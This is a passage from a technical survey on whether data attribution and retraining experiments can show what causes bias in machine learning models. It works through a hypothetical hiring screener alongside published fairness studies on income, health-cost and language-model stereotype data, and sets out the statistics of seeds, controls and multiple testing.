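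The income dataset, Adult, has a known flaw. It records household income for married people, which makes married men look like high earners. Deleting all married people, about 47% of the data, removed almost all of the disparity. However, this group was not among Gopher's top explanations, because the ranking divides by group size. For the neural network, influence functions also greatly underestimated the effects of removing groups, so the measured reductions are more trustworthy than the search that chose the groups.

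### Changing labels and weights

Yao and Liu tested their alternatives to deletion, such as changing an example's label or group. They replaced the highest-scoring examples with altered versions and retrained the model ten times for each setting. Their data included Adult, COMPAS (records of criminal defendants), CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and a synthetic dataset of 1,000 examples.

Changing labels reduced the disparities substantially in the real datasets but not in the synthetic one, where every label was correct. Yao and Liu suspected that errors in the real labels explained the difference. When they added label errors to the synthetic data, changing labels became more effective. This is a valuable control because only the label errors differed between the two tests. It supports the view that label errors can contribute to unfairness, but it doesn't identify which of the real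 labels were wrong. An employer could narrow the selection-rate gap by relabelling enough rejected women as accepted, even if recruiters had been right to reject all of them.

IFFair, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the labels unchanged and lowers the weights of records that appear to favour one group over the other. With logistic regression, the version that sets a separate weight for each record more than halved the disparity in 19 of 28 combinations of dataset and fairness measure. The results for selection-rate gaps were less consistent with a small neural network. The table compares them with frequency weighting, a simple method that gives more weight to rare combinations of group and outcome and does not use attribution. Gaps are in percentage points, and a minus sign means the gap reversed.

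| Prediction (groups compared) | Original gap | IFFair | Frequency weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good credit (age) | 13.5 | 4.0 | 25.3 |
| Not reoffending, COMPAS (race) | 16.0 | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| Use of medical care (race) | 11.6 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Law students passing (sex) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Low violent crime in an area (race) | 43.2 | 38.2 | 32.0 |
| High income, Adult (sex) | 19.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |
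| Bank customers subscribing (age) | 0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |

IFFair reduced every gap, by about 30% on average but only about 10% for Adult. Frequency weighting was less reliable and nearly doubled the credit gap. It did better than IFFair in two of the three comparisons by race, though it was less accurate on COMPAS (59% against 62%). A method can therefore greatly reduce a gap without any information about which individual records influenced the model.

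Wang and colleagues reduced disparities in almost the opposite way. They added a fairness penalty to training and estimated each example's influence on that penalty. They discarded the examples with the least influence, whether that influence was helpful or harmful, and retrained the model with the penalty. On the Adult dataset, a small neural network reached its best balance between fairness and accuracy with 20% to 40% of the data. Discarding the same amount at random left the disparity high.

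According to the researchers, the least influential examples can lie close to the cut-off between a yes and a no, so removing them lets the cut-off move to a place where the groups' acceptance rates are closer. The discarded examples can't reasonably be called the cause of the unfairness, since the method chose them for having so little influence on fairness. However, when the researchers used the method on a model that detects toxic comments, the model could no longer make informative predictions once less than 20% of its data remained.

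### Improving accuracy for the worst-served group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, looked for training examples that lower a model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst. Their method, D3M, requires group labels for the validation examples but not for the training examples. It selects data in four steps.

1. It uses TRAK to estimate how much each training example raises or lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer on each validation example.
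2. It averages these effects within each group. Write τ(g)ᵢ for the average effect of training example i on group g.
3. It combines the averages into one score, giving more weight to groups on which the model has a higher loss ℓ_g: Aᵢ = Σ_g exp(ℓ_g) τ(g)ᵢ / Σ_g exp(ℓ_g).
4. It removes every example with a negative score and retrains the model.

Suppose the loss is 1.0 for women and 0.3 for men. Women then get 67% of the weight and men 33%. If a training example has an effect of −0.2 on women and +0.3 on men, its score is 0.67 × (−0.2) + 0.33 × 0.3 = −0.03, and D3M removes it. With equal weights, the score would be positive and D3M would keep the example.

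In their main demonstration, Jain and colleagues trained a model on CelebA photographs to tell young faces from old ones. They deliberately chose 40,000 photographs of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so a model that learned to associate women with youth would do well on most of the training data. They tried several ways of repairing the model.

| Repair | Photographs removed | Accuracy on the worst-served group |
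|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 56.7% |
| Discard photographs at random until the groups are equal | 30,000 | 68.5% |
| Remove five kinds of photograph, such as "young" people with grey hair | All of those kinds | 68.4% |
| Keep all the data but draw equally from each group during training | 0 | 75.6% |
| D3M | About 10,000 | 75.6% |

Jain and colleagues report that D3M worked better than balancing the data by discarding photographs, and removed 2.4 times fewer of them (three times fewer, going by the rounded counts in the table). Drawing equally from each group worked just as well as D3M and didn't remove any photographs. D3M's advantage over equal sampling is that it doesn't need group labels for the training data, which an employer may not have.

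Jain and colleagues also tested D3M on four types of object in ImageNet, where no one had planted a bias. In the group of red wolf photographs where the original model did worst, it recognised 23% of the wolves, and the repaired model recognised 52%. For strawberries that were not on a plate, accuracy rose from 36% to 52%. These figures are rough because each type had only 50 test photographs. Overall accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed.

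Like equal true positive rates, better accuracy for the worst-served group does not guarantee a smaller selection-rate gap.

### Finding a planted bias

When researchers plant a bias in the training data, they know which examples a method should find. Yao and Liu flipped labels in the Adult dataset at different rates for different groups, and their method found the flipped labels with high precision. Correcting those labels made the model fairer. Pradhan and colleagues planted examples designed to make a model unfair. A standard tool for finding unusual data detected none of them, but almost 70% were in the two clusters of records with the highest estimated influence.

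For language models, the closest test is one in which Panda and colleagues used f-INE to search for planted, biased instructions about Joe Biden. The top fifth of their ranking held more than three times as many planted instructions as expected by chance. If the planted instructions were a small part of the data, the top fifth would also contain many innocent ones.

Planted biases are probably easier to find than the biases a court would consider. Fifty instructions with the same slant on the same politician are likely to have similar gradients, but prejudice in hiring records may be spread over thousands of decisions, most of which also reflect an applicant's experience and qualifications. Each record may look normal on its own, and there may be no clear line between the biased records and the rest. High scores on planted examples are therefore weak evidence of how many of the old office's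 refusals a method would find.

The data and models in these studies are also small by current standards. Most of the tests that used data about people relied on a few familiar datasets, especially Adult, COMPAS, the German credit data and CelebA, and the models were often logistic regressions or networks with one or two layers. None of the studies tested a hiring tool that an employer was using.

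### Repairing a model and explaining it

A successful repair may not explain a disparity, because different repairs can have the same effect. The simplified hiring screener copies past acceptance rates. Recruiters accepted 1,500 of 5,000 men (30%) and 900 of 5,000 women (18%), a gap of 12 percentage points. Several different deletions would each narrow that gap by 4 points.

| Records removed | Number removed | Men's rate | Women's rate | Gap, in points |
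|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30.0% | 18.0% | 12.0 |
| All the old office's records | 2,000 | 30.0% | 22.0% | 8.0 |
| Refusals of women by other offices | 909 | 30.0% | 22.0% | 8.0 |
| Acceptances of men, from any office | 270 | 26.0% | 18.0% | 8.0 |

Retraining would confirm all three repairs. A method that selected for the largest reduction per record would choose the 270 acceptances of men, even if all those men were well qualified. Removing them makes the screener stricter with men, which partly offsets the disparity but does nothing about the old office's treatment of women.

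The published experiments have the same problem. In the police data, Pradhan and colleagues compared Gopher with a simpler search method, which selected white people who were stopped outdoors, were not thin and did not fit a relevant description. Removing this group reduced the disparity by 27%, slightly more than removing Gopher's top group did, although it was the smaller group. The two groups may overlap, but investigators would describe the source of the disparity differently depending on which of the two results they saw.

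A repair can also work on several different faults, so its success doesn't show which one was present. In *FairIF*, Wang, Wu and He (2022) used influence functions to reweight training examples so that a model would be about equally accurate for two groups on both positive and negative cases. They tested this on images of odd and even digits with red or blue backgrounds, treating background colour as the protected group. They planted a different fault in each of three datasets.

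- Only 15% of the images were red. The difference in true positive rates fell from 1.1 to 0.7 percentage points with a convolutional network.
- Blue backgrounds appeared on 85% of one class of digit and 15% of the other. The difference fell from 3.0 points to 0.3.
- One class had a quarter as many images as the other. The difference fell from 0.8 points to 0.4.

Wang, Wu and He also report that their method can reduce unfairness that a model acquired in pretraining, before it saw the examples that the method reweights. This is the clearest case of a repair that doesn't locate the cause, because the new weights compensate for something the model had already learned from other data. Similarly, an employer who bought a pretrained language model and fine-tuned it on hiring records could reduce a gap by reweighting those records, even if the gap came from the pretraining text.

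### Is a successful repair evidence of the cause?

Defenders of these methods can reply that retraining is the right test. If the gap would have been smaller without certain records, those records contributed to it, even if removing other records would also have worked. Similarly, fuel is a cause of a fire even though removing the oxygen would also have put it out. Pradhan and colleagues build this view into their definition of a root cause.

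The reply is correct but limited. A verified removal is much better evidence than a high attribution score, because it measures the counterfactual that the score only estimates. It supports the claim that if the employer had trained the screener in the same way without these records, the gap would have been smaller by the measured amount, at least with the seeds tested. But the reply doesn't apply to FairIF's compensation for pretraining, because FairIF reweights records instead of removing them. It also doesn't justify two further conclusions that people may draw.

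Causal responsibilities can add up to more than 100%, so they are not shares of the blame. In the hiring example, deleting 732 acceptances of men would close the gap completely, and so would deleting 2,000 refusals of women, which means each set of records would have a causal responsibility of 100%. Pradhan and colleagues recognise an extreme version of this problem. Deleting all the data would give a perfectly unbiased model that guesses at random, but would not explain the bias. They deal with this by favouring small groups. That is sensible for an engineer who wants to keep most of the data, but a bias is no more likely to come from a small group than from a large one. In Adult, the group with the known flaw was almost half the dataset.

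Changing records can reduce a model's bias even when the original records were correct. Gopher can suggest changes to records as well as deletions. For the Adult dataset, one suggestion was to relabel divorced, separated and widowed people aged 45 or over as married. The new entries were false, but they reduced the disparity by 13.8%, slightly more than the 13.3% from deleting the records.

Similarly, a successful repair could not establish that the old office's recruiters were prejudiced. An investigator would have to check the applications to see whether the women they rejected were as well qualified as the men they accepted.

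## Can training choices other than the data be shown to cause bias?

The employer could also narrow the selection-rate gap without changing any records, for example by moving the cut-off or by training the screener to predict something other than recruiters' decisions. Researchers can show that such a choice contributes to a disparity by changing only that choice and measuring how the disparity changes. Attribution scores are little help here because they only estimate the effects of changing the data.

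### Why attribution scores miss these choices

In the notation f(w) = φ(A(w)), the effect of a design choice is φ(A(**1**)) − φ(A′(**1**)), where A′ differs from A only in that choice. Reweighting the existing records cannot give this number, because it changes w but not A.

An attribution method will still rank the records, and put one at the top, even if the whole gap comes from A. A reader can't tell from the ranking that the problem lies elsewhere.

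Some design choices can also be described as changes to the data. Choosing a new target, for example, gives every record a new label, which is like giving the 10,000 original records a weight of zero and 10,000 relabelled copies a weight of one. But influence functions are reliable only for small changes, and this one would replace the entire training set.

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) partly avoids the problem by comparing datamodels computed for two algorithms on the same training set.

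1. For each test image, they remove the part of the first datamodel that points in the same direction as the second.
2. They look for patterns in what remains, which reflects training images that matter mainly to the first algorithm.
3. They find the test images that best fit each pattern, and a person guesses what feature those images share.
4. They add that feature to other images and measure how models trained with each algorithm respond.

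One test compared bird classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers pretrained on ImageNet. Adding a yellow patch to an image raised confidence in the label "landbird" by 12% in the models trained from scratch and lowered it by 4% in the pretrained models. Adding a human face raised confidence in "landbird" by 4% in the pretrained models and lowered it by 1% in the models trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore weakened one misleading clue and strengthened another. The researchers used datamodels to decide what to look for, but the evidence for pretraining's effect came from testing models trained in both ways.

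### Changing one choice at a time

| Choice | What the tester changes | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Target variable | The outcome that the model learns to predict | Retrain |
| Features | The information about each person that the model receives | Retrain |
| Objective | The loss, for example by adding a fairness penalty | Retrain |
| Model type or size | The formula, or its number of parameters | Retrain |
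| Compression | How coarsely to round a finished model's parameters | Compress again and re-score |
| Filtering | The rule for which data to keep | Retrain |
| Seed | The starting parameters and the order of the data | Retrain several times |
| Decision threshold | The cut-off between yes and no | Re-score |

The threshold is the easiest choice to test because changing it doesn't change the model. For example, the employer could apply three cut-offs to the screener's existing scores for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

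| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Gap, in points | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 50 | 5 | 0.50 |
| In use | 300 | 180 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 800 | 670 | 13 | 0.84 |

The strict cut-off has the smallest gap but the worst ratio. The lenient one has the largest gap, but its ratio is above four-fifths. Whether the cut-off made the disparity worse therefore depends on both the measure and the cut-off it is compared with.

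The effects of other training choices are hard to predict without retraining. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, Pham and colleagues, 2021) tested 22 techniques meant to reduce bias and found that 15 increased at least one measure of it. Soares and co-workers found no obvious relationship between a language model's size and its fairness, as summarised in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023).

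### When cost stood in for health

Many American health systems use algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if the algorithm gave them a risk score at or above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify.

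The programme was for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted their medical costs. Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm did not use race and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but it still underestimated Black patients' needs.

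The researchers then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
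| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The new model was better at identifying sick patients but worse at identifying expensive ones, so someone who thinks the programme exists to save money could still defend the original target.

The manufacturer ran a similar test on 3.7 million patients. With the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The manufacturer kept the sample, features and training process but switched to a target that combined cost with health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

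Obermeyer and colleagues also report that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. The figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. It measures the size of the disparity rather than the effect of the target, which the retrained models measure.

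Searching for bad records would have been a poor way to find this problem. Every medical bill could have been correct, and a model trained with any one group of patients removed would still have predicted cost rather than health. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

### How much can chance change the result?

The 84% reduction is too large to dismiss easily as chance, but many effects are smaller. Qian and colleagues trained each of 27 image models 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. The results still differed, because software that runs calculations in parallel can round numbers differently each time. In the most extreme case, the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%, but in another model it varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

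One of the models scored 17.9% in one training run and 20.4% in another on a measure of disparate impact, where zero is fairest. A US legal case had used 20% as the limit, so the first run would have passed and the second would have failed. Researchers often overlooked this variation. Qian and colleagues found that only 11 of 32 papers on fairness in deep learning had used more than one training run.

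Ganesh and colleagues tested which random choices matter most. They trained small neural networks to predict income from census data, 50 times for each setting. In each run, they tracked the average difference between men and women in true and false positive rates. When they changed the starting parameters but kept the data order, this measure rose and fell almost identically in every run, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. When they changed the order but kept the starting parameters, the correlation was 0.04.

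Predictions changed most often for women with high incomes, the smallest group in the training data. Ganesh and colleagues could also shift accuracy between groups by training a finished model for one more pass through the same data in an order they chose.

In these experiments, the fairness scores of checkpoints from a single run varied about as much as the final scores of 200 separate runs. An employer with saved checkpoints might therefore be able to estimate the role of chance without retraining the screener many times, though the experiments used small networks.

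### Stereotypes across the training of language models

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues examined both chance and data as possible causes of bias in language models. They measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints of models that other groups had trained. The models included 10 that differed only in their random seed and 25 that differed only in their data recipe, meaning which text the developers included and how they filtered it.

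The main results come from two benchmarks. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet has 2,106 similar comparisons. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, adjusted for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Neither benchmark measures decisions about real people, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a larger selection-rate gap.

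In OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, bias rose fastest during the first 7% of pretraining. Overall bias scores then stayed fairly stable, even through the later training that turned the model into an assistant. The models' bias toward a stereotype also tended to be stronger if its words often appeared together in the training text. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that models learn stereotypes along with other patterns of language.

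Yahia and colleagues then disrupted how models from three families processed the word for a group, such as "Italy", and tried to restore each model's original preference by copying in internal values from an undisrupted run. Values from the finished assistant restored the preference in the earlier model about as well as the earlier model's own values did, and the reverse was also true. Fine-tuning had apparently left the source of the preference largely intact, so an investigator who searched only the fine-tuning data could miss it.

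Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) found in *How Far Can Bias Go?* that an earlier OLMo model underrepresented women when writing about occupations, and that instruction tuning reduced the imbalance. However, they gave the original model unfinished statements and the tuned versions questions, so the prompts may explain some of the difference. They also didn't retrain any models, so the link they found between the training text and the outputs is only a correlation.

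### What small categories do to the figures

The 10 models with different seeds had similar overall scores on CrowS-Pairs, between 48.84% and 52.77%, a range of 3.94 percentage points. For stereotypes about physical appearance, the range was 19.44 points. Yahia and colleagues conclude that an overall score can hide larger differences within particular types of bias.

Most of this contrast could come from the number of sentence pairs. Only 72 pairs concern physical appearance, so each is worth 1.4 points and the whole range amounts to 14 pairs. If a model chose the stereotype independently in each of n pairs with probability p, its score would have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). The last column below gives this standard deviation, using the average score across the 10 models as p.

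| Category | Pairs | Range across seeds, in points | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,677 | 3.94 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 6.69 | 2.25 | 2.22 |
| Gender | 320 | 4.38 | 1.31 | 2.75 |
| Physical appearance | 72 | 19.44 | 5.91 | 5.83 |
| Disability | 65 | 12.31 | 3.91 | 5.55 |
| Other | 11 | 27.27 | 8.78 | 15.07 |

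If models answered each pair by tossing a coin, their scores would vary almost exactly as much as observed, both for physical appearance and for the benchmark as a whole. But real models probably answer many pairs the same way whatever the seed, as the low variation for gender suggests, so the seed may have a real effect on stereotypes about appearance. The range of 19.44 points is only weak evidence of that effect, and it doesn't show that the seed affects these stereotypes five times as much as it affects bias overall.

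### Can one source take the blame?

The 25 data recipes let researchers test claims such as "Reddit made the model racist". Removing Reddit from the Dolma 1.7 text collection brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. But race scores moved in opposite directions, so one benchmark would support the claim and the other would contradict it. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score from 56.17% to 55.28% but raised the score for physical appearance.

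All the models trained on the same amount of text, so removing Reddit meant replacing it with more of everything else. The effect could differ in a collection with different contents.

Yahia and colleagues scored only one seed for each recipe, so chance could also explain the differences they found. Race scores varied by 6.69 points on CrowS-Pairs and 4.26 on StereoSet when only the seed changed, although those models were smaller. Every removal from Dolma 1.7 raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance, but each comparison used the same original model. If that model happened to have a low score, every removal would seem to increase bias.

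Mixing Dolma 1.7 with another collection, DCLM-Baseline, gave different patterns on the two benchmarks.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.17% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 57.66% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 58.56% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 58.62% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 59.15% | 61.92% |

The CrowS-Pairs score rises steadily, which would fit the simple explanation that DCLM-Baseline contains more bias. On StereoSet, however, the 75% mixture scores higher than either collection alone. If this effect is real, it comes from the combination and can't be explained by assigning each document a fixed amount of blame. But it may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for that mixture runs from 61.43% to 65.54% and doesn't include variation between seeds.

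The effect of filtering also depended on the data. Keeping only the top 10% of documents ranked by a quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points for one collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for DCLM-Baseline. A developer testing whether the filter causes bias would reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two collections they used.

### When data and design are both necessary

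Suppose the old office's recruiters made prejudiced decisions, but every applicant also took a fairly marked skills test. The employer could train the screener to predict either the recruiters' decisions or the test scores.

| | With the old office's records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Target: recruiters' decisions | 12 | 8 |
| Target: test scores | 8 | 8 |

Removing the records narrows the gap by 4 points, and so does changing the target. Doing both also narrows it by only 4 points, rather than the 8 you would get by adding the separate effects.

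Statisticians measure this with an interaction term, which is the gap with both factors, minus the gap with each one alone, plus the gap with neither. Here it is 12 − 8 − 8 + 8 = 4, so the whole 4-point increase comes from combining the two factors. Shapley values would give 2 points to the records and 2 to the target, but that equal split comes from the rule for sharing credit, not from anything about the screener. One could reasonably blame the recruiters for their prejudice or the employer for copying their decisions, but that is a judgement about responsibility, which more retraining would not settle.

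The health algorithm's bias also depended on both the target and the data. The algorithm predicted cost, which understated Black patients' needs because less money was spent on their care. Predicting cost would have done much less harm if equally sick patients had cost the same. If the target had been health, the difference in spending would have mattered less, though it might still have mattered somewhat because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions.

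Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, measured interactions between design choices on a larger scale. They predicted who had public health insurance, using every combination of nine choices, including the features, the type of model and the cut-off. For each of the 61,440 combinations, they calculated the largest difference between any two racial groups in true or false positive rates. These differences covered the full range from 0 to 1.

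The way the researchers split the data into training and test sets explained 37.5% of the variation, the cut-off explained 8.1%, and the interaction between the two explained 31.3%. The cut-off that picked out a tenth of the people gave the least fair results on average when the split kept the proportion of insured people the same in both sets, but the fairest with any other kind of split. How much unfairness this cut-off causes therefore depends on how the data is split.

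These percentages depend on which options Simson and colleagues included. The split also determines who is in the test set. Because the smallest racial group made up about 0.01% of the data, a few people could determine the largest difference between groups, so some of the apparent effect of the split may come from how the researchers measured fairness. When they evaluated each model in 28 ways without changing it, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 for 94.5% of the models.

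## What experiment would show that particular data caused a disparity?

The strongest evidence would come from a controlled experiment in which the employer trains the screener many times with the suspect records and many times without them, keeping everything else the same. Attribution scores would help choose which records to test, but the conclusion would come from comparing the retrained models, so it would not depend on the scores being accurate.

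1. Fix the disparity measure and the population. Here these are the selection-rate gap at the current cut-off and the pool of applicants from which the 1,000 men and 1,000 women came.
2. List the candidate groups of records, such as those from each office, before seeing any results.
3. Use attribution scores to rank the groups, and choose the leading ones for testing.
4. Train the screener with and without each chosen group, using many seeds.
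5. As controls, remove the same number of random records, and the same number of similar records from elsewhere.
6. Report the change in the gap with its uncertainty.
7. Measure the change again on applicants who played no part in the earlier steps.

Bouadi and colleagues came closest to this design when they compared removing top-ranked training tasks with removing random ones. They also tried removing the bottom-ranked 5%, which slightly improved the model. Jain and colleagues ranked named groups of photographs, such as "young" people with grey hair, rather than single examples. They averaged the scores within each group and removed the five groups with the worst averages.

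Choosing the measure of disparity in advance matters because different measures can support opposite conclusions. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with different seeds and levels of audio compression, then compared error rates across demographic groups. In a balanced test of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression explained 8%. For the gap between men and women, compression explained 88% and the seed 9%. The researchers had chosen the ethnicity gap as their main measure before seeing any results; if they had chosen afterwards, they could have made either factor look decisive.

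### The old office's records

Suppose the employer's screener is more complex than the simplified one that copies acceptance rates, and its gap depends on the random seed. The employer trains it with 20 different seeds under each of four conditions, and the gap's standard deviation across seeds is 1.5 points in each condition.

| Records removed | Average gap, in points | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|
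| None | 12.0 | – |
| The old office's 2,000 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 at random, drawn afresh for each run | 11.8 | 0.2 |
| 2,000 from other offices, matched by sex, job and year | 11.6 | 0.4 |

The standard error of the 5.0-point difference is

√(1.5²/20 + 1.5²/20) = 0.47 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 4.0 to 6.0 points. Both controls changed the gap by less than one standard error, so neither a smaller dataset nor the mix of jobs or years explains the result.

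The employer has to decide how closely the second control should match the old office's records, in which 980 women were refused and 20 accepted. If the control set also contained 980 refusals and 20 acceptances of women, removing it might narrow the gap as much as removing the old office's records. That would suggest that refusals of women matter whichever office made them. The old office could still be partly responsible for the gap, because it made an unusually large number of those refusals.

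The women's selection rate is now 23% and the men's is still 30%, so the gap has narrowed from 12 points to 7. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77, which is still below four-fifths. The experiment shows that, under this training procedure, including the old office's records widens the average gap among these applicants by about 5 points. It doesn't explain the other 7 points, and it doesn't show that the old office's recruiters were prejudiced or that the employer's previous way of hiring would have produced a smaller gap.

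### How many runs, and how many applicants?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly

n = 15.7 σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation across seeds. With σ at 1.5 points, 20 runs per condition can reliably detect a difference of about 1.3 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take 36.

The number of seeds needed can vary widely between measures. Ginjala and colleagues also measured disparity by dividing the highest group's error rate by the lowest group's. To detect a change of 0.5 in this ratio, they would have needed five seeds for ethnic groups but 94 for accents. They warn that these figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude, because they estimated the spread from six runs. More training data also reduced the effect of the seed on most measures, so an employer can't assume that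 the number of seeds needed in another study will suit its own.

More seeds do not remove the uncertainty that comes from having tested only 2,000 applicants. Suppose that removing the old office's records changes each person's chance of selection by a different amount, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points among women and 15 among men. Sampling applicants then adds a standard error of

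√(25²/1,000 + 15²/1,000) = 0.92 points.

Combining this with the 0.47 from the seeds gives a standard error of 1.03 and an interval of about 3.0 to 7.0. This wider interval applies to the population the 2,000 people came from, whereas the narrower one applies just to those people.

Likewise, testing more people doesn't reduce the variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the sampling interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. If a paper trains one model and bases its interval only on the test set, the interval therefore leaves out the variation between seeds, which may be the larger source of error.

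Fresh applicants should ideally come from a later period or a different source, since models that perform alike on data similar to their training data can perform differently on other data. In the same study, overall error rates across six seeds differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by as much as 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings.

### Should the employer remove, relabel or replace the records?

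Removing records also changes how the model is trained. If the employer makes the same number of passes through 8,000 records instead of 10,000, the screener gets 20% fewer training steps. Bouadi and colleagues avoided this by keeping the number of steps constant, but the model then sees each remaining example more often. The random control accounts for either side effect because it removes the same number of records.

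A random control cannot correct for a change in the data mixture. Lee and colleagues found that their model solved 15 more arithmetic problems after they removed some of its web text than after a random removal of the same size. But removing web text also raised the share of arithmetic in the training data from 50.0% to 57.1%, so the improvement could have come from the loss of that text or from the larger share of arithmetic.

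Relabelling tests the old office's decisions more directly, because it keeps the applications and changes only the outcomes. Reviewers who don't know the applicants' sex could decide the old office's cases again, and the employer could train on the new decisions. If the gap narrows by 5 points, using the original decisions instead of the reviewers' caused that part of it. As a control, the same reviewers could decide 2,000 cases from other offices, to check whether they are simply more generous than recruiters. Relabelling is especially useful where the labels look wrong. Jain and colleagues noticed many labelling errors in the kinds of photograph their method had flagged, such as platinum blond hair labelled as grey.

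Replacing the records keeps the size of the dataset and the number of training steps constant. The result depends on the replacements, so the employer must choose them before seeing any results.

### Correcting for many candidates

If the employer lists 40 groups, by office, year and recruiter, and none has an effect, testing each at the 5% level will produce two false findings on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

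The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.125%. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 5% × k/40, and accepts every result up to the last one that passes. Ginjala and colleagues applied it to seven comparisons and found a clear effect of compression in only two, in opposite directions. The old office's effect is more than ten times its standard error, so it would remain significant under either correction, but an effect of 1 point would not.

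Ranking the groups by attribution first can greatly reduce the number of training runs needed. Testing all 40 groups with 20 seeds each would take 800 runs, while testing the top five would take 100, plus the controls. MAGIC suits this task because, as Chen and colleagues point out, one calculation gives a prediction for every possible subset of the data. A poor ranking could leave the most important group untested, so the employer should also test a few low-ranked groups.

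Using new seeds and new applicants for the final test avoids overstating the leading group's effect, a problem that probably affected Gopher's search. It also means the correction only has to cover the groups that reached the final test, not all 40.

Redundant sources are harder to test. If the screener learned the same pattern from two offices' data, removing either office's data alone may leave the disparity unchanged, so the employer should also remove likely duplicates together. Forty groups form 780 pairs, too many to retrain the screener for each one. Attribution scores are little help in choosing between pairs, because a pair's score is usually just the sum of the two groups' separate effects. The employer would have to choose pairs on other grounds, such as whether two offices shared a manager.

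### The screener in use

The results from the 20 seeds apply to the employer's procedure for building screeners, but applicants dealt with only one screener. If runs with and without the records are independent, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. The average difference is 5.0 points, but most individual pairs would then differ by between 0.8 and 9.2 points.

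To study the screener in use, the employer would need only two training runs. The first would repeat the original run exactly, to check that it produces the same screener. The second would repeat it with the old office's records at zero weight.

However, removing any 2,000 records might shift the gap by several points with that seed, so one run without the old office's records isn't enough to show that those records had an unusual effect. The employer could also retrain without each of 99 random sets of 2,000 records in turn, always with the original seed. If removing the old office's records narrows the gap more than all 99 random removals do, the p-value is 1 in 100.

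### When full retraining costs too much

Retraining a screener on 10,000 records costs little, and small language models have become affordable to train too. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019, and that training a slightly better model now takes three hours and costs about $73. The 80 runs in the example would cost less than $6,000 at that price.

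The experiment would be too expensive to run on the largest models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive single runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Eighty runs at $100 million each would cost $8 billion.

An employer who fine-tuned someone else's language model can avoid most of this cost by repeating only the fine-tuning. That experiment can't measure the effect of the pretraining text, and it still needs several random seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examined cognitive biases in models fine-tuned on the same instructions with three seeds. Some seeds gave bias scores near zero and others gave much higher ones, though averages across seeds were more informative than individual scores.

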